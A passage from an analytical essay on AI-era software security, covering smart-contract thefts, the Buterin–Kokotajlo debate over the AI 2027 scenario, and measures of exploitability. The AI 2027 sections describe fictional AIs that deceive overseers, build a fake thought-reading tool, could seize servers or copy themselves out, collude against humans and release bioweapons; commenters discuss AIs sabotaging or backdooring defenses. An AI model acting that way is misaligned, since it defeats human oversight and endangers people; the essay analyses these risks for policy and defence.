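The results on EVMbench were more hopeful. Peng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2 percent of the benchmark's vulnerabilities after being told which mechanism was broken. Huang and colleagues also told their agents where the flaw was, and showed them the attack, but the repairs had to work with real traffic and the agents had only 30 minutes. A developer who hasn't launched yet is in a better position than the agents in either study, because they know what the contract is for. None of these tests includes a model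 from the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Cyber, so the scores for both attack and repair are probably already out of date.

### Which property was missing

Huang and colleagues sorted their 541 thefts by cause, and each cause suggests a property that somebody would have had to state:

| Cause | Share of thefts | An example of a property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | 32% | No series of trades leaves a trader with more than before |
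| Price manipulation | 23% | Nobody can profit by pushing a price up and down within one transaction |
| Access control | 18% | Only the owner can create tokens |
| Input validation | 17% | Every payout matches a payment the contract has checked |
| Reentrancy | 9% | Nobody can withdraw again before the contract has recorded the first withdrawal |

The properties about owners are short and nearly the same for every contract. The property about prices is harder to write because it has to describe an attacker with a flash loan and all the markets that attacker could move.

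The largest recent theft through an arithmetic error hit Balancer, an exchange where people deposit tokens in shared pools and others trade against them. Thieves drained its second version on 3 November 2025. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at more than $100 million on nine blockchains, while *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) puts it at $128.64 million on six.

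Some pools held wrapped tokens, which are worth slightly more than the plain tokens they stand for. Suppose a wrapped token is worth 1.1 plain ones and a trader asks for nine of its smallest units. They are worth 9.9 plain units, but the contract would round this down and charge 9. Someone who does this ten times pays 90 and can sell all 90 wrapped units together for 99. On a trade of billions of units the error is still less than one unit, and the developers noted the rounding in a code comment and expected its effect to be minimal.

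The attackers first shrank the pool so that the rounding would matter. Balancer let traders temporarily owe it pool tokens, the shares that depositors receive. The attackers swapped borrowed shares for nearly everything in the pool, then made trades so tiny that the rounding was a large part of each. Each trade lowered the pool's calculated value, and so its share price, until the attackers could buy back the shares they owed for much less than they had taken out.

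Auditors had reviewed this code several times, and it even had proofs. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) describes what the company, which sells a tool for verifying contracts, had proved in 2022. The users' shares never add up to more than the total supply, and nobody can create shares unless the pool's assets increase. Both properties are close relatives of "the sum never changes" in the transfer example, and both remained true during the theft. With hindsight, Certora named two others that would have exposed the bug. The first forbids a profit from trading one token for another and back. It looks roughly like this in the form of a rule:

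```
rule swap_and_back:
    before := trader's balance of A
    got    := swap(amount of A, for B)
    swap(got of B, for A)
    assert trader's balance of A ≤ before
```

A solver then searches for an amount and a pool that make the last line false. The other property is that no user action may lower the value of a share.

The rule is five lines long, but proving it is harder because the arithmetic in Balancer's pools is complicated. Certora warns that simplifying the arithmetic makes proofs easier but can hide small rounding errors that add up. For Balancer's third version, Certora proved the rule only for simplified pools and added tests where the tool could not handle the full calculation. Trail of Bits recommends that developers write down such invariants, test them with fuzzers, and keep monitoring the contract after launch.

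Monitoring would have had to be quick to stop the theft, which Barda and colleagues say took less than half an hour. Certora noticed it 30 minutes after it started and found the cause after two and three-quarter hours.

A bridge locks money on one blockchain and releases or creates the same amount on another. In May 2026 thieves took about $11.6 million from the Verus bridge because its code lacked a check on an amount. The property to prove, that the bridge never pays out more than somebody paid in, is easy to state. An attempt to prove it would have failed at the missing check, provided the proof covered the code that reads messages from the other blockchain.

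**KelpDAO.** The $292 million theft from KelpDAO's bridge did not depend on a mistake in the contract. The contract released tokens when a verifier, an outside service that watches the other blockchain, confirmed that somebody had returned the same amount there. The messaging service LayerZero lets its customers require several verifiers, but KelpDAO required only one. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) describes the verifier as compromised. In LayerZero's account, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Blamed for $290m KelpDAO Crypto Heist*, the attackers never got into the verifier. They replaced the software on two of the servers that supplied its data about the other blockchain, then flooded the remaining servers with traffic so that the verifier relied on those two. It then confirmed a return of tokens that had never taken place.

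Someone could have proved that the contract pays out only when its verifier agrees, and the money would still have been lost. Proving that it pays out only when somebody has really returned the tokens requires assuming that the verifier is honest and correctly informed. Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of modeling, argues that writing this assumption down would have alerted KelpDAO, because $1.07 billion depended on it. LayerZero says it had already recommended using more than one verifier. KelpDAO blamed LayerZero's systems, but it seems to have lacked caution more than information.

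More verifiers help only if they don't all get their information from the same servers. A limit on withdrawals would help no matter who is deceived, and it is a property of the contract alone, so engineers could prove that the contract enforces it. If the contract released at most 2 percent of its holdings per day, the attacker could have used the forged message to take about $21 million before somebody had to decide whether to stop the bridge. Honest customers who wanted to move more would have to wait.

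After the theft, a council that can intervene in the Arbitrum blockchain froze about $71 million of the stolen money. The victims were lucky that the council existed, but it can also freeze anybody else's money, and d/acc is meant to make such groups unnecessary.

Even a correct contract can fail if the compiler is wrong. In July 2023 thieves took tens of millions of dollars from pools on the exchange Curve. The pools' source code was correct, but some versions of the compiler for Vyper, a language for writing contracts, produced faulty locks against reentrancy. A proof about the compiled code would have covered this, and so would a verified Vyper compiler built the way Leroy built CompCert.

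### Are verified contracts robbed less often?

A simple count of thefts could easily give the wrong answer about whether verification makes contracts safer. Suppose 100 verified contracts hold $100 million each and 10,000 unverified ones hold $100,000 each. In one year thieves rob two of the verified contracts and 100 of the others, or 2 percent compared with 1 percent. But if each verified contract attracted 50 times as many attempts as an unverified one, a single attempt against it was 25 times less likely to succeed. Thieves do have reason to prefer rich targets, since Xiao and colleagues found that the size of a haul depends mainly on how much money the contract holds and shows no clear relation to how complex its code is.

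It is just as easy to give proofs too much credit. Teams that pay for proofs also tend to pay for audits, bug bounties and experienced programmers, so thieves might rob them less often even if the proofs achieved nothing. A fair comparison would match contracts by the money they hold, their age and their other protections. It would also need a list of contracts that nobody robbed, which collections of thefts can't provide. Researchers would have to decide whether Balancer counts as verified, since it had proofs but not the one it needed. We would learn more from comparing particular properties, such as whether anyone had proved the rule about trading back and forth, than from studying "verified" contracts in general.

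### The money

The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that thieves, using all methods, took about $3.8 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, $1.7 billion in 2023, $2.2 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. The totals follow no steady trend, partly because single thefts can be so large. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page on which its staff approved transfers.

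Thefts through flaws in contracts are a smaller part. The 541 thefts that Huang and colleagues collected total about $1.1 billion over roughly six years. The largest was $513 million and the median was $49,000. Contracts hold over $100 billion according to OpenAI, so the thefts amounted to roughly 0.2 percent of that value per year. The true rate could be several times higher, because the collection is incomplete and the value held has changed a lot. KelpDAO lost about 27 percent of what its bridge held in one transaction.

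In April 2026, KelpDAO and the exchange Drift lost $577 million between them, more than half as much as those 541 thefts combined. Neither loss depended on a bug in a contract. At Drift, according to Runtime Verification, attackers spent weeks deceiving the people whose approvals controlled the money.

This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of d/acc. Thieves would be unlikely to spend weeks befriending employees if they could empty a contract by finding a flaw in its public code, so the best-guarded contracts may already be harder to attack than the people around them. But stolen keys and deceived staff were common before AI could audit code, so little of that security can be credited to AI yet.

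The evidence about old code favors attackers. Balancer's pools were exploited about three years after Certora's review, through a flaw that anyone could have read in the meantime. Attackers will be able to scan old contracts that can't be changed with better models each year. The developers can scan them too, but if they find a flaw, they can only try to get the money out first. Developers can scan a new contract before releasing it, for a dollar or two per scan, and if the program is small and has a clear purpose, they have a fair chance of identifying the right properties to check.

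## The dispute with the authors of AI 2027

The previous sections covered attacks by people using AI tools. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes an AI that attacks on its own initiative and is better than people at everything. It was written by Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each AI to build the next, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. In one of the two endings, called "race", an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin thought the scenario made this too easy for the AI.

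### Who hacks what in the scenario

In AI 2027, the training that teaches OpenBrain's Agent-1 to write code and use the web also makes it a good hacker. In early 2027 its successor, Agent-2, is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies, which find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond.

The most important break-in comes that February, when China steals Agent-2. The thieves use the administrator account of an employee who helps them, willingly or not. They extract encryption keys through a side channel and copy about 4 percent of the model from each of 25 servers, in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has cut DeepCent's main site off from outside networks and divided it internally. So AI 2027 doesn't assume that a strong AI can break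 into everything.

Dean (2025) gave numerical estimates in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. He defined a "hacking horizon" as the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take five top professionals. He also estimated the chances that OpenBrain's best AI could seize some of the company's servers, so that people could regain control only by shutting them down, and that it could copy itself to a computer elsewhere.

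| Date | Hacking horizon | Could seize some servers | Could copy itself out |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 1% | under 1% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 5% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 30% | 4% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 80% | 30% |

The last horizon amounts to a century of full-time work for the five professionals. These are guesses, and the probabilities rest partly on a poll of ten security professionals. But the figure for December 2026 doesn't look too high. Mythos sometimes took over a simulated network that would take one person 20 hours, or a team of five four hours if they could divide the work perfectly.

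Dean was also less pessimistic about defense than his table suggests. He lowered the chance that DeepCent would lose control of a copy from 50 percent to 10 percent because of the security around it, and he "tentatively" expected both countries to approach "a defense favoured limit" through 2028. In the scenario's other ending, "slowdown", the two sides reach a deadlock in cyberwarfare once their AIs are about equally capable. When OpenBrain pulls ahead again, it slows China's progress by 40 percent.

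The deaths in the race ending depend on a different failure. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend, and OpenBrain has put it in charge of network security. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes that some copies of Agent-4 look for holes in the network while others patch them. Agent-4 could probably take over some of its own servers, but it has little reason to escape, since an AI that seems loyal gets to design its successor.

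That successor, Agent-5, wins the trust of officials and then a role in the military. It reaches an agreement with the Chinese AI, and they design a system to replace them both, Consensus-1. By the time Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors, it has its own factories and robots, and governments do as it directs. People have already given it control of the computers that matter, so it doesn't need to hack the world's computers.

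### Buterin's premises

Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, even though cancer and aging have been cured by 2029. He argued that better air, fast detection of infections and stronger immune systems could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. He wrote that these measures would save most people only if local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control run physical security, Consensus-1 can't disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, and it doesn't persuade people that defending themselves is pointless.

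Many pessimists regard the hacking condition as hopeless. Buterin's case against them goes roughly like this:

1. The best-built software has been getting fewer bugs per line, and sandboxes and smaller trusted cores limit the harm from the bugs that remain.
2. If only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker will find lots of bugs for a while.
3. If such tools are openly available, developers will run them on every change and remove the bugs before release.
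4. The bugs that survive, because intentions are complicated or the software is unimportant, won't give an attacker complete control of the systems that keep people alive.
5. The scenario assumes superintelligence, so its world should be able to reach this state quickly.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because critical systems involve complicated intentions too. If engineers prove that only an authorized operator can disconnect a city from the power grid, and the utility has made Consensus-1 an authorized operator, the AI can cut the city's power without violating the theorem. Buterin's example of complete control over a machine is the easiest part of the problem to specify.

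Buterin argues that if the scenario's 100 million "Wildly Superintelligent" copies of an AI, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, cannot produce code without such flaws, then superintelligence is nowhere near as powerful as AI 2027 describes. He thinks hardware will also need to be made secure, with factories designed from the start so that people can verify the chips. He admits that he is more optimistic than most very smart people in computer security, and that his arguments become more compelling the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive.

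### What the dilemma establishes

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, and commented on it passage by passage. He didn't comment on the dilemma, but he answered the broader charge of inconsistency. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies buy up, merge with or crush their competitors. Amazing technologies appear, but nearly all come from misaligned AIs working together.

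That answer works for software as well. Someone can accept that a superintelligence could write flawless code for every power station and still expect the stations to run flawed code, because the AI that could fix it is on the attacker's side. Before the power stations are safe, several more things have to happen:

- A sufficiently capable AI does the work for the defenders.
- The defenders can confirm that they got what they asked for.
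- Operators install it before an attack.
- Nobody then gives the attacker a password.

If each of these were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, all four would happen 41 percent of the time.

The other half of the dilemma also has a gap. A superintelligence might fail to write unbreakable software because such software is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. That objection is weak for a small, critical system, though. People proved seL4's code correct in 2009 without AI, and it's hard to believe that a superintelligence couldn't extend the proof to more of the machine.

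The dilemma is a good argument against the claim that a superintelligence could break into any computer, however carefully built. It doesn't refute the AI 2027 story, in which defenders can hold out against hackers and still lose because they trust the wrong AI.

### Too little time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, said in Kokotajlo's thread that he hadn't read the essay. He was criticizing the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked where the AI was that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. The question is fair, but there is much more money in secure browsers than in curing that psychosis, and Mozilla did use AI to search Firefox for vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable tools. His question applies better to the booking company, which has little reason to act until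 something goes wrong.

Kokotajlo objected more specifically to Buterin's claim that the world's second-strongest AI could put defenses in place. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too big for that AI to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects aligning it to take more than three months of extra work. Tom Davidson, who also studies the risk of an AI takeover, replied that both building defenses and taking over the world involve years of physical work, so six months shouldn't be decisive.

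AISI's estimate that open models are four or five months behind the best ones falls between Kokotajlo's two figures. But in the scenario, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week by September 2027, so a four-month gap would equal about 17 years of research at the old pace.

Installing software takes time even when an AI can write it quickly. Suppose a country has 1,000 power and water plants, and an AI can rewrite and prove the control software for all of them in a day. If each plant can install it only during a yearly shutdown, and the shutdowns are spread evenly, updating every plant takes a year. An AI that attacks in the first six months would find at least 500 plants still running the old code.

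In AI 2027, though, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes about 30 months later. That is enough time for every plant to have two shutdowns. The owners don't use the time to protect themselves from the AI because they believe the AI is on their side. Buterin can therefore use the scenario's dates to answer the objection that there is too little time. He has a harder problem if the AI sees people replacing its easiest targets and decides to attack early.

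Security professionals have doubts about the speed too. Dean reports a November 2024 poll that asked them to imagine the US government making AI security its top defense priority, with more than $100 billion to spend. Six of 27 agreed that it could then secure a single leading AI project against the most capable governments within six months, and 15 disagreed. The security engineer ekr (2026) wrote in a July 2026 working draft that the current situation favors attackers and may do so for some time.

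Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario and predicted that he would get stuck on who builds the defenses. Kokotajlo thought nobody would be able to build an AI analyst that resists superhuman persuasion until 2028, and that by then OpenBrain's AI might be undermining whoever tried. Buterin's best reply is to start early, with defenses such as verified software. Engineers can write a small kernel and prove it correct with the tools of 2026, and the proof will still hold against a superintelligent attacker as long as its assumptions do.

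### Defenses from a hostile supplier

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest objection to Buterin's argument. In Kokotajlo's thread he pointed out that in the scenario AIs would make all the defensive technology, and that the best AIs are allied with one another. If a defense would block a takeover, those AIs could decline to make it or make it badly. Another forum user, Viliam, gave the example of air filters that stop every virus except the one the AI plans to use.

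Davidson doubted that an AI could do this without giving itself away. He said OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat a great idea that only the humans had as a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that the public doesn't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, yet the company can neglect the reforms that experts would rank highest without people agreeing that it is acting in bad faith. Lukas Finnveden, who also works on AI risk, objected that OpenBrain has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would go differently if all of OpenBrain distrusted the AI and wanted these defenses, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it.

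Leaders could act on such distrust most effectively in software. A proof that a program is correct covers every input, whereas nobody can test an air filter against every virus that might exist. Defenders can also check the proof even if an enemy wrote it. It's easier to notice when the AI holds back, too. If ordinary models were proving kernels correct in 2027 and a far stronger model appeared unable to do so in 2028, its owners would have good reason to worry.

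Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks this fails against a superintelligence. He was discussing tools that an AI might give people to check whether it was keeping a promise. He wrote that even mathematically verifiable tools would exploit bugs in our proof checkers or mislead us about what they do. The invalid proof that Lean's kernel accepted in July 2026 shows that his worry about checkers is realistic. Using several independent checkers and theorems short enough to understand would greatly reduce how much people have to trust the AI, but wouldn't remove the need for trust entirely.

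Dean adds a way to bypass the checker. He expects that AI may eventually write most of the security code in use and could put backdoors in it. A proof would expose a backdoor only in the code it covers, and the record of verified software suggests that the backdoor would be in code outside the proof.

Some important tools have no exact specification. In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, it gives accurate results in every test but falsely shows that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Nobody could have asked for a proof that the tool worked, because nobody knows how to define a harmless thought mathematically.

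**Would the AIs cooperate against humans?** Demski thought Buterin's argument required a world with many independent AIs, and doubted that even hundreds of companies would produce one, since they would train their AIs on similar data with similar methods. Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that a single AI that sided with humans could expose all the others. Finnveden answered that people might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth.

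People could often judge one AI's accusation against another when it concerns software. An AI that accuses another of planting a backdoor can supply a working exploit for engineers to run, which is much easier to check than a claim about the other AI's motives. But the accuser could have planted backdoors of its own and not reported them.

### Attacks that go around software

Buterin's three conditions concern defenses against a sudden attack. Kokotajlo agreed that these defenses could prevent a quick total victory but disputed that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. Even if France's power grid and networks withstood superintelligent hacking, he wrote, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

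Finnveden pointed out that Buterin's condition about local control is meant to deal with this, since no single AI would command all the weapons. He doubted that local police could resist a national army, but thought a government might buy military AI from several companies. Kokotajlo expected the government not to do so, because it would slow it down in the race with China, leaders would already think OpenBrain's AI was safe, and the AI would lobby against the idea.

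Buterin aimed to deter an attack, which is more modest than winning the war. He wrote that a high probability of an attack at least partially failing could deter a powerful AI from trying one. The scenario gives this some support, because Consensus-1 cares about succeeding reliably and waits unusually long before it turns on people. But it uses the wait to gain more factories and more trust, so delaying the AI by another year helps only if people use the year better than it does.

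Secure software therefore takes away some of the AI's options but doesn't by itself prevent a takeover. A bomb could still cut off the electricity to a hospital that the AI can't hack, or the hospital could put the AI in charge of its computers. Buterin called his arguments speculative and included physical security and persuasion among his conditions, so he can accept most of this objection. It is stronger against anyone who takes secure software as a reason to stop worrying about an AI takeover.

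### What each side would do

Buterin still wants to slow superintelligence down. He thinks it would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He thinks the least intrusive way to delay it is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. The technology for making hardware secure would also help countries check that others were complying. He insists that the treaty must not exempt the military, because he regards people close to the military as the main source of risk.

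Buterin also wants many people to have strong AI. He wrote that defense is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead", so he thinks it becomes riskier to treat open models as simply bad or to help one American company win a race against China. He doesn't conclude that people should speed up work on the most advanced AI as long as they publish it.

He prefers to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting all the wolves. Finding every attacker requires watching everybody, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance and use it. Patched servers, verified kernels and clean air give an intruder much less to turn against people.

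Kokotajlo accepted Buterin's point about open models and shared his worry about building a single dominant AI and trusting it to be good. The only item on Buterin's policy list that he thought he might disagree with was equipping everyone to defend themselves rather than relying on catching attackers. He wrote that we stop murder mostly by catching murderers, because body armor for everyone isn't feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs are always aligned.

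To get there, Kokotajlo wants countries to govern the development of advanced AI together. He believes this could work even though he thinks AI generally favors offense over defense. His main disagreement with Buterin is about relying on defense. Buterin expects time and wide access to leave people with lasting defenses, while Kokotajlo doesn't want our survival to depend on them. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, objected in the thread that the permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto any binding treaty. Buterin's hardware treaty would face similar political obstacles.

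Larsen and colleagues have since argued for delay in more detail. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that they had called for an international deal, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky cofounded, go further and propose that a coalition led by the same two countries halt dangerous advances in AI, while people keep access to today's safe applications.

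In July 2025, AI 2027 pushed back its median forecast for superhuman programming by a year and a half, though it still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. Kokotajlo had already agreed with Buterin that more time leaves more room for defensive technology.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, uses Buterin's condition that others keep up as its setting, giving OpenBrain close competitors. When OpenBrain adopts a faster way of reasoning that people can't read, NeuroMorph quickly does the same. A third company, Elaris Labs, keeps its AI's reasoning readable because it values its reputation for reliability. The competition gives people an AI they can monitor more easily, but also pressures every company not to slow down.

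Wide access carries risks in the meantime, since the open model GLM 5.3 has built attacks against Firefox. Defenders can't necessarily trust an open model either. ekr warns that a model trained by an untrusted party may behave maliciously even when it runs on your own computer, and considers it critical that trusted providers offer both hosted and open models.

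## Measuring whether software is getting harder to exploit

Buterin's claim gives no date, but people can check from year to year whether attackers have to spend more to break in. The number of published vulnerabilities, the figure newspapers quote most often, is one of the worst measures of this.

### Counting published vulnerabilities

Zero Day Clock, a website that compiles public vulnerability records, counts 57,883 new CVEs in the first eight months of 2026. About 36,000 of them appeared in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as in the first half of 2021, though that doesn't mean software has become four times worse.

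Suppose the booking company usually publishes two CVEs a year. It then runs an AI scan, finds 30 old flaws, repairs them all and publishes 30 CVEs. Its program is now safer, but its record looks 15 times worse than before, and worse than that of a rival that publishes no CVEs because it never looks for flaws.

Counts also rise when numbering rules change. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, and many software makers routinely file records for their own products. Zero Day Clock warns that its data can't separate this effect from the effect of more thorough searching.

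Mozilla's switch to separate CVE entries for bugs its own staff find shows how much reporting practice can change the number of entries. As late as 1 September 2026, it published a single CVE number for a group of "internally found bugs" in Firefox 154, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-84144* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla switched because it expected the CVE rules to change. For a release that fixes 40 internally found bugs, Mozilla would once have published one entry and now publishes 40. Another company could fix 40 such bugs and publish none, since software makers don't have to assign CVE numbers to bugs they find themselves.

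The share of published flaws that are exploited can fall even when the number of exploited flaws rises, so a lower share doesn't show that software is getting harder to exploit. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that this share fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. But the number of exploited flaws rose by 10 percent over the previous six months. The share fell because the number of published flaws (CVEs) rose by 45 percent.

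### Bugs per thousand lines

Buterin's 2025 reply to AI 2027 has a similar problem. To show that defenders were gaining, he extrapolated a trend line of bugs per 1,000 lines of code, which he took from a survey by Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report. An AI-written survey may copy figures wrongly or mix projects that aren't comparable, and readers have to check the original studies to find out.

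Even a perfect survey could count only the bugs that somebody had found. Mozilla's burst of repairs in April 2026 means that Firefox's earlier measured bug rate was too low, not that Firefox had suddenly become worse. The measured rate may also be too low for every other surveyed program that nobody has searched with a strong model.

The line is also based on the assumption that developers use top-quality security techniques, so it is weak evidence about the makers of booking software. An attacker may need only one bug, and the total number of bugs can rise even as the number per line of code falls. A program of 100,000 lines with one bug per 1,000 lines has 100 bugs. If the rate halves while the program grows to 300,000 lines, it has 150.

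In his 2026 essay, Buterin bases his hope on a chart of the trend in CVEs and writes that the number of vulnerabilities has declined for decades. The yearly total of CVEs has risen, so any decline must be in something narrower, such as flaws per line or flaws in one product. Google's comparison of Rust with C in Android is much better evidence, because both languages are used in the same project.

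### Zero-days in real attacks

Counting attacks comes closer to measuring whether software is getting harder to exploit. In *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), Charrier, Sadowski and other Google threat researchers count the vulnerabilities that attackers used before a patch was public. They tracked 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The monthly average rose from eight to 11 in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which covers the period to August. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 in August alone. Without August the average would be about nine, so that month accounts for more than half of the rise.

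Counts of zero-days used in attacks include only those that somebody noticed. Suppose attackers use 200 zero-days one year and defenders notice 40 percent of them, or 80. The next year attackers use 150, and defenders, who have better tools, notice 60 percent, or 90. The count has gone up although attackers used fewer zero-days.

Charrier and colleagues give examples of this difficulty. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of zero-days in 2025, a historic low. They think browser makers' defenses are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding. They probably undercount attacks on routers and firewalls, because few of those devices run software that detects intruders.

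Better defenses can raise the count of zero-days, because attackers may need more of them for each attack. Zero-days against phones rose from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because several attacks needed three or more vulnerabilities in a row. If every attack in 2025 had used three, there would have been five attacks, compared with nine in 2024 if each vulnerability had been enough by itself. Researchers also recovered more full chains of vulnerabilities than before, which accounts for some of the rise.

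Counts of exploited vulnerabilities depend heavily on who keeps the list. For the first half of 2026, Garrity's company VulnCheck lists 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239, and CISA's official catalog lists 82. Reported growth rates differ too. Rapid7 (2026) reports that exploited flaws of high or critical severity doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146, while VulnCheck's total for the same year rose by 15 percent.

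Numbering may also affect these lists, since a flaw without a CVE number is hard to include. Zero Day Clock says numbering didn't cause the growth in exploited vulnerabilities. But Garrity found that the growth since 2024 closely followed a decision by several security firms to issue more CVE numbers for WordPress plugins, the add-ons to a popular program for building websites.

### From publication to attack

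The time between the publication of a vulnerability and the first known attack shows how long defenders have to react. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Many people would conclude that attackers now work a third faster. Grouping the figures in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a different picture:

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
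|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within 31 days | 336 (38%) | 191 (39%) |
| 32 to 365 days after publication | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after publication | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month hardly changed. The median fell mostly because flaws over a year old made up a smaller share of the list.

A surge in published flaws can shorten the median time from publication to exploitation even if attackers get no faster. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 flaws every year, and attackers exploit ten of them within a month and ten more two years later. Half of each year's new attacks then come within a month of publication. If researchers publish 2,000 flaws this year, attackers working at the same speed exploit 20 of them within a month, plus ten from two years ago. Two thirds of this year's new attacks are then that quick, so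 the median drops below a month.

The starting date can be wrong too. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 28.96 percent of the flaws on its 2025 list by the day the CVE was published, up from 23.6 percent in 2024. The share fell to 23.43 percent in the first half of 2026. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some makers had announced a flaw publicly before it received a CVE number. Attacks on such flaws can look like zero-days when they are actually attacks on users who were slow to patch.

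According to VulnCheck, about 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in the earlier periods Garrity gives. These figures don't support the claim by Rapid7, which sells security services, that the warning time defenders used to have "has largely disappeared".

Google's figures are more worrying. The total number of exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. The number exploited only after a patch existed, which is the total minus zero-days, rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to exploit the patch gap by comparing software versions and reading announcements. In one case, an AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication,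 and five more groups were doing so within seven.

### What buyers pay

Exploit prices are an attractive measure because buyers and sellers have money at stake. In 2015 Zerodium, a firm that bought exploits and resold them to governments, offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone through a web page. By 2019 it offered $2 million for an iPhone attack that required no click, and $2.5 million for one on Android. The highest offer from a competitor, Crowdfense, was $3 million in 2019. In 2024 Crowdfense offered between $5 million and $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits.

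A sevenfold rise in the top advertised price in nine years, far more than inflation, fits the idea that phones have become harder to attack. But the offers aren't all for the same kind of attack, and buyers' demand has also grown. Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days in 2025 to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups, the first time they had seen this. Advertised prices also serve partly as publicity, and most sales are secret.

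Prices can also fall. In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because sellers had offered it too many. This was more informative than any record price because it showed directly that supply exceeded demand.

AI makes exploit prices harder to interpret because it can shorten the time an exploit works. Suppose a spy agency values access to a certain phone at $100,000 a month and expects an exploit to work for 24 months. It will pay up to $2.4 million. If the phone's maker starts scanning its code with AI and usually finds the flaw within six months, the agency will pay only $600,000, although the phone has become safer. The price per month of access would be a better measure, but calculating it requires knowing how long exploits last. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied over 200 zero-day exploits and found that they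 lasted 6.9 years on average. Their study and the 2024 price list both long predate the AI models that matter here.

### The age and cost of the next bug

If defenders are running out of old bugs to find, the ones they discover should eventually be younger. Suppose the booking company has added ten bugs a year for ten years and found none of them. If a scan finds half of the 100, those bugs will be five years old on average. Once the old ones are gone, only the current year's ten are left to find, and they are about six months old on average.

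The average age of the flaws being fixed should jump when a much better tool arrives and then fall. In a 2022 USENIX Security study, the estimated average lifetime of a vulnerability was over four years, ranging from about two years in Chromium to seven in OpenSSL. Nearly half of the Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in late October were probably at least three years old, so the average age has hardly begun to fall.

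If developers search only their latest changes, they will find only new bugs, however many old ones remain, so the age of the bugs they find is a misleading measure. Bugs are also hard to date because a programmer who tidies up an old line can make its flaw look new.

The cost of finding the next bug measures depletion more directly. If a scan of the booking program from the race model, with its 100 easy vulnerabilities and five hard ones, costs $300, the first scan finds about 30 bugs at $10 each. The tenth finds 1.3 on average, at about $230 each. If a new model then finds each remaining bug with probability 0.5, its first scan finds about 3.5 bugs, and the cost per bug drops to $87.

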